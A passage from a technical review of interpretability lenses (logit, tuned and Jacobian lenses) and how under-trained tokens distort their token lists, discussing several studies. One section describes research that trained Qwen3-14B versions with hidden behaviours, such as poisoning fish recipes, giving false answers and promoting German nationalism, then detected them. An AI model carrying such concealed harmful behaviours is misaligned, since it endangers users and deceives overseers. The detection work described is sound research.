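with any learned gain included in w_t. Each token thus has its own direction at each layer, J_ℓᵀ w_t. Under-trained rows that share a direction u at the output also share the direction J_ℓᵀ u at layer ℓ, so they can still enter a list as a block. A researcher can compare the lengths of these directions for under-trained and ordinary tokens at every layer. Where the under-trained ones are unusually long, the lists need a mask most.

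The J-lens also omits a constant. Around a typical activation, the final vector is approximately

h_final ≈ J_ℓ h_ℓ + c, with c = average of h_final − J_ℓ × (average of h_ℓ)

and the J-lens uses only the first term. The average final vector is what gives never-right tokens their low scores. If part of it is in c, the J-lens loses part of that penalty, and so does the logit lens, which has no constant either. The tuned lens has the constant b_ℓ, which can supply the penalty for every vector, including one that contains no information.

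From the formulas, we would therefore expect under-trained tokens to appear more often in the lists from the logit lens and the J-lens than in those from the tuned lens, where frequent tokens are more likely to be the problem. A researcher could test this by recording the average score of known unused tokens under each lens at each layer, then adding c to the J-lens and checking whether those scores fall.

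### Anthropic's comparison of lenses

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review a paper by Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the company. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes tests on prompts that require a known intermediate step. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model presumably has to identify France before it can answer Paris. A lens does well on this prompt if it ranks "France" high, even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

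The J-lens did better than the logit lens on these tests. According to the review, most of the difference comes from counting effects on later tokens, since versions of the J-lens limited to the next token were only mildly better than the logit lens. Correcting the coordinates therefore explains only part of the advantage in these scores. Gurnee and colleagues also report, according to the review, that the next-token versions still gave better lists than the logit lens in earlier layers, which the scores may not capture well.

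The J-lens also beat the tuned lens, whose early advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant. The review's explanation for the J-lens's better result is that the tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer's contents, so it can return associated concepts that the model has not computed yet. The Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if a concept were slightly stronger, so the J-lens is less prone to returning such associations.

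Gurnee and colleagues also found more noisy artefacts when they included the last layer in the calculation. The review's version of the J-lens stops at the second-to-last layer. It is unclear why the last layer adds noise, but it sets many of the outlier dimensions that favour frequent tokens, so they would be a sensible place to look for the cause.

The template lens, a further variant, kept producing a few irrelevant words. Gurnee and colleagues removed them with a filter that they call unprincipled. If researchers decide case by case which words are irrelevant, they can also remove words that contradict the expected result. A threshold on the repeat rate, chosen using separate texts, would avoid this.

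The standard J-lens formula has no comparable step. It scores every token in the vocabulary and sorts the scores, so a user who wants to exclude under-trained tokens has to add a mask.

### Results in GPT-2 and Qwen

The J-lens loses its advantage in GPT-2. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's predicted next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. This measure favours the logit lens, because the J-lens is also meant to find words that come later, but the J-lens did worse on later tokens too. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed little.

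Leaving out the first positions of each text helped much more. In the early layers, the J-lens's median rank for the predicted token averaged 8,320 with all positions included, 1,937 without the first 16, and 408 without the first 32. Very large vectors at the start of a text, such as those that create attention sinks, could be distorting the average Jacobian.

Part of both lenses' performance came from GPT-2's built-in bonus for frequent tokens. Subtracting this bonus moved the right token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so without the bonus the J-lens ranked the right tokens lower than chance would. The tokens ranked above them could be under-trained tokens or ordinary rare words. The ranks don't show which, but printing the lists would.

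The ranks can be misleading. A modified J-lens that kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each J_ℓ beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces. A lens that returns commas for every text can get a good average rank because commas are often correct, but the repeat rate immediately reveals the problem.

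The results were better in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. For the review, its author and two collaborators fitted a J-lens for this model on 25 texts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions because their vectors are large. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. Scores on word associations looked poor, but the review counts that test as a success because the data allowed only one right answer and related words ranked much higher than others. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker than Claude.

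For most of these tests the score was the harmonic mean of the rank:

harmonic mean = 1 / (average of 1/rank)

This score is very sensitive to the first few ranks. If the right token is sixth on every prompt, behind the same five under-trained tokens, masking those five improves the score from 6 to 1. If the right token is at rank 500, masking them improves the score only to 495. When two lenses are compared by this score, a mask could therefore help one much more than the other, so a fair comparison would report both lenses' scores with and without the mask.

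### Reading a theme from the list

In many studies, researchers infer what the model is representing from the tokens at the top of a list. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens returned "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues take these words as signs that the model was tracking its progress.

Under-trained tokens are unlikely to imitate such specific and fitting words. A greater risk is that readers will select the tokens that support their interpretation. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 50 layers produces 1,000 lists. At ten tokens per list, that makes 10,000 entries, and some of them will fit almost any story. According to the review, the J-lens is likely to produce many false positives and should be used mainly for generating hypotheses. The review also suggests giving a language model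 the top ten tokens from every position and layer. Masking under-trained tokens would matter more in that case, because one that enters every list would appear 1,000 times in the text the second model has to interpret.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* contains a theme reading with several controls. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours. One version learned to give former German city names, such as Danzig, when asked for a place related to a number, and then began to bring up German nationalism in other conversations. They suspected that this training had also changed how the model processes ordinary prompts. To test this, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary prompts before training from the average after training, and applied the logit lens to the difference.

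The 12 matches for the German behaviour described earlier were in the top 100 tokens at layer 32 of 40. Two other versions, one trained to put poison in fish recipes and the other to give false answers, had no matches with their own word lists. As a control, Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the comparison on the recipe prompts themselves, where the training must have left a trace. The lens returned 10 words about poison or fish, so it can show that theme when it is present.

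Masking under-trained tokens is unlikely to overturn the German result. Well-trained tokens such as "Germany" and "Deutschland" would stay in the list, and the tokens that move up could only add matches. Masking is more likely to change the two zeros. If under-trained tokens filled many of the 100 places for the fish version, words about poison might rank just below them. The control makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a stronger trace could rank above the under-trained tokens while a weaker one ranks below them.

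The word lists are a bigger concern than under-trained tokens. Kutsyk and Zieliński added translations after seeing which languages were common in the top 100. The German list includes "hallo" and "entwicklung" ("development"), both of which are among the top tokens they print. These words indicate the German language more than German history. A word list fixed in advance, or scored on a second training run, would be more convincing.

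They also added each difference vector to the activations while the model answered 12 questions about its own behaviour. The share of questions on which it named the hidden behaviour rose by 0.25 with the German vector, but fell by 0.58 with the fish vector and by 0.08 with the vector for false answers. Some of the new answers mentioned the German Reich and Prussia. The test is small, and 0.25 corresponds to only three questions, but the result doesn't depend on a token list.

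### Concluding that nothing is readable

Crowding is most serious for negative conclusions, because a relevant token just below the cutoff counts as absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) draws such conclusions about function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

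Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf applied the logit lens to prompts without examples and without the function vector. A task counted as decodable if the right token was among the top 10 in more than 10 percent of cases at the best layer, and as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10 percent correct answers. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of steerable-only combinations as 14.

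If the right token is at rank r and m masked tokens are above it, masking moves it to rank r − m. Masking the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B could therefore bring a token into the top 10 only if it was already among the first 566, and from rank 566 only if all 556 masked tokens were above it. Reporting the ranks of the right tokens, and how many under-trained tokens precede them, would show whether under-trained tokens are crowding the right ones out of the top ranks.

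In the most striking case, much of the gap between steering and the logit lens comes from comparing a steered model with an unsteered one, and crowding looks like the wrong explanation. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the function vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88 percent correct answers with the best prompt wording. Without steering, the logit lens had the right token in the top 10 in at most 5.6 percent of cases. That maximum was at layer 32, the last one, where the lens shows the model's own output and under-trained tokens should score low. The low reading there is probably accurate, since the model answered only 8 percent of these prompts correctly without examples or steering.

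Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector. The right token was in the top 10 in at most 7.8 percent of cases at any later layer, although the steered model usually answered correctly. If these layers include the last one, the scored token can't usually have been the first one the model produced. The model may have written another token before the capital, since an answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in its first five tokens. Or the scoring may have looked for the wrong form of the token, such as "Paris" without a leading space. Either problem would make a readable answer look unreadable, and masking under-trained tokens wouldn't fix it.

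Nadaf separately projected the function vector itself onto the vocabulary. Like other difference vectors, it lacks the penalty that normally keeps the scores of under-trained tokens low, so this projection is more exposed to noise from those tokens than the first. Nadaf counted how many of the top 50 tokens matched any right answer for the task. The lists contained fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", even for tasks on which the vector gave over 90 percent correct answers. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, not the answers.

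The shares of right answers are small but higher than randomly chosen tokens would give. The table assumes that each task has at most 95 answers, each one token long.

| Model family | Approximate vocabulary | Highest share expected by chance | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 0.0007 | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | 0.0004 | 0.014 to 0.017 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 0.003 | 0.034 to 0.035 |

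The chance level would be higher if the scoring accepted several spellings of an answer. Difference vectors from unrelated tasks would also be a better baseline than random choice, because many answers are common words. A mask could raise the reported shares somewhat, but even if the share in Mistral doubled, 93 percent of the list would still be unrelated to the answers. It is therefore safe to say that the lists contain mostly other tokens, though they may still contain some trace of the answers.

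The fragments alone don't identify the cause. "aber" is the German word for "but" and could be well trained. Function vectors also work best in early or middle layers, where the coordinates may differ from those at the output. Nadaf trained a tuned lens to check for this, and it closed only one of the 14 gaps. But this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not have undone even the rotation in the toy example above, which moves information from one coordinate to another.

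Nadaf's strongest test uses a small neural network trained to predict the answer from an activation. The network learns its own output weights, so under-trained rows in the model's unembedding matrix can't add spurious tokens to its results. It recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. A control network, trained on the same activations with shuffled answers, provided a baseline for performance without real information about the task.

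The other five combinations are weaker evidence of absence than they seem. Three involve the colour of an object. There are only about eight colours, so the network and the control can both score well just by learning which colours exist and listing them all in the top 10. The fourth involves synonyms, where most answers in the test set probably never appeared in training. The same problem probably affects plurals in the base Llama model, where the network found 5.6 percent of the answers and the plain logit lens found 70 percent. The remaining combination is the first letter of a word in the base Llama model, where the network scored 33 percent and the control 31 percent.

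Nadaf's results show that a vector can steer a model well without a meaningful token list, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that the answer is absent from the activations.

### Describing whole collections of lists

Other studies count the kinds of tokens in the lists instead of interpreting each list. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to argue that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer and 33 percent at the last. About 80 percent of those early frequent tokens had changed by the final layer.

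Masking under-trained tokens can only increase the first figure, because the mask leaves frequent tokens at the top in place and may let one replace an under-trained token there. The logit lens result could change more, because most of its top tokens in early layers are outside the 1,000 most frequent.

The tuned lens's constant, b_ℓ, is a more serious problem for the interpretation. If it produces most of the early output, the first-layer result reflects what the lens learned about average text as much as what the model has computed. Gupta and colleagues checked for bias in the lens by retraining it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, which still dominated the early layers. This rules out a simple effect of how often the lens was trained on that token, but it doesn't separate the constant's contribution from the activation's. Feeding the lens activations from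 other texts would do that, because if its list of tokens stays the same, the list can't come from the text.

Studies of which language a model "thinks" in also count tokens, and differences in row length are a further problem for them. The review suggests that English tokens may have longer rows, which would give them more extreme scores and make them more likely to appear in any top-k list. Suppose a vocabulary has 20,000 English and 20,000 Chinese tokens, and a random vector gives them normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1.2 for English and 1 for Chinese. On average, 8.6 English tokens and 0.6 Chinese tokens score above 4. English makes up 93 percent of the tokens above that score, although the vector encodes no language.

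Removing under-trained tokens would not correct this, because both groups in the example are well trained. The language of the text used to fit the lens also matters, as He and colleagues showed with Jacobian lenses. A claim about a model's internal language therefore needs at least two controls. One is to fit a lens on text in each language, and the other is to measure each language's share of the token lists for matched random vectors.

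### Preset candidates and swaps

Some methods avoid most of these problems by comparing a few preset candidates, such as "France", "Spain", "Italy" and "Japan", instead of ranking 100,000 or more tokens. The order of the candidates depends only on their own scores, as in the comparison of "bug" with "insect". The candidates can still differ in row length or frequency, so their average scores on unrelated texts are a useful baseline.

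The protection applies only to the order among the candidates. Gupta and colleagues tracked the options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions and found that all four moved into the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model. Those ranks are in the full vocabulary, so crowding could make the options seem to arrive later than they do, but it would not change which of the four is ahead at a given layer. Choosing the candidates after reading the lists also weakens the protection, because noise may have influenced the choice.

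Gupta and colleagues supported the result with an experiment that used no lens. They took the activation from a question about whether a text is positive or negative and inserted it into Pythia 6.9B while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters when they inserted the activation in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer. The change came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated, which is good evidence that the lens was detecting a real change in the model in this case.

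Causal swaps go further by changing the concept that the lens appears to have found. Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each of two J-lens directions an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. If the directions for "France" and "Spain" are perpendicular and have length 1, an activation with 3 units of the first and 1 of the second becomes one with 1 and 3. The researcher then checks whether the model's answer changes from Paris to Madrid. Under-trained tokens can't affect this test unless one of the two chosen tokens is under-trained.

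A swap could also succeed without the model using the intermediate step. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, so exchanging countries could change the answer directly. According to the review, this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked significantly better than swapping the answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, swapping the answer always worked better on the factual questions. The review suggests that these questions were too easy and contained many closely related pairs like France and Paris. The swaps on these questions therefore don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step, even though no under-trained token could have distorted them.
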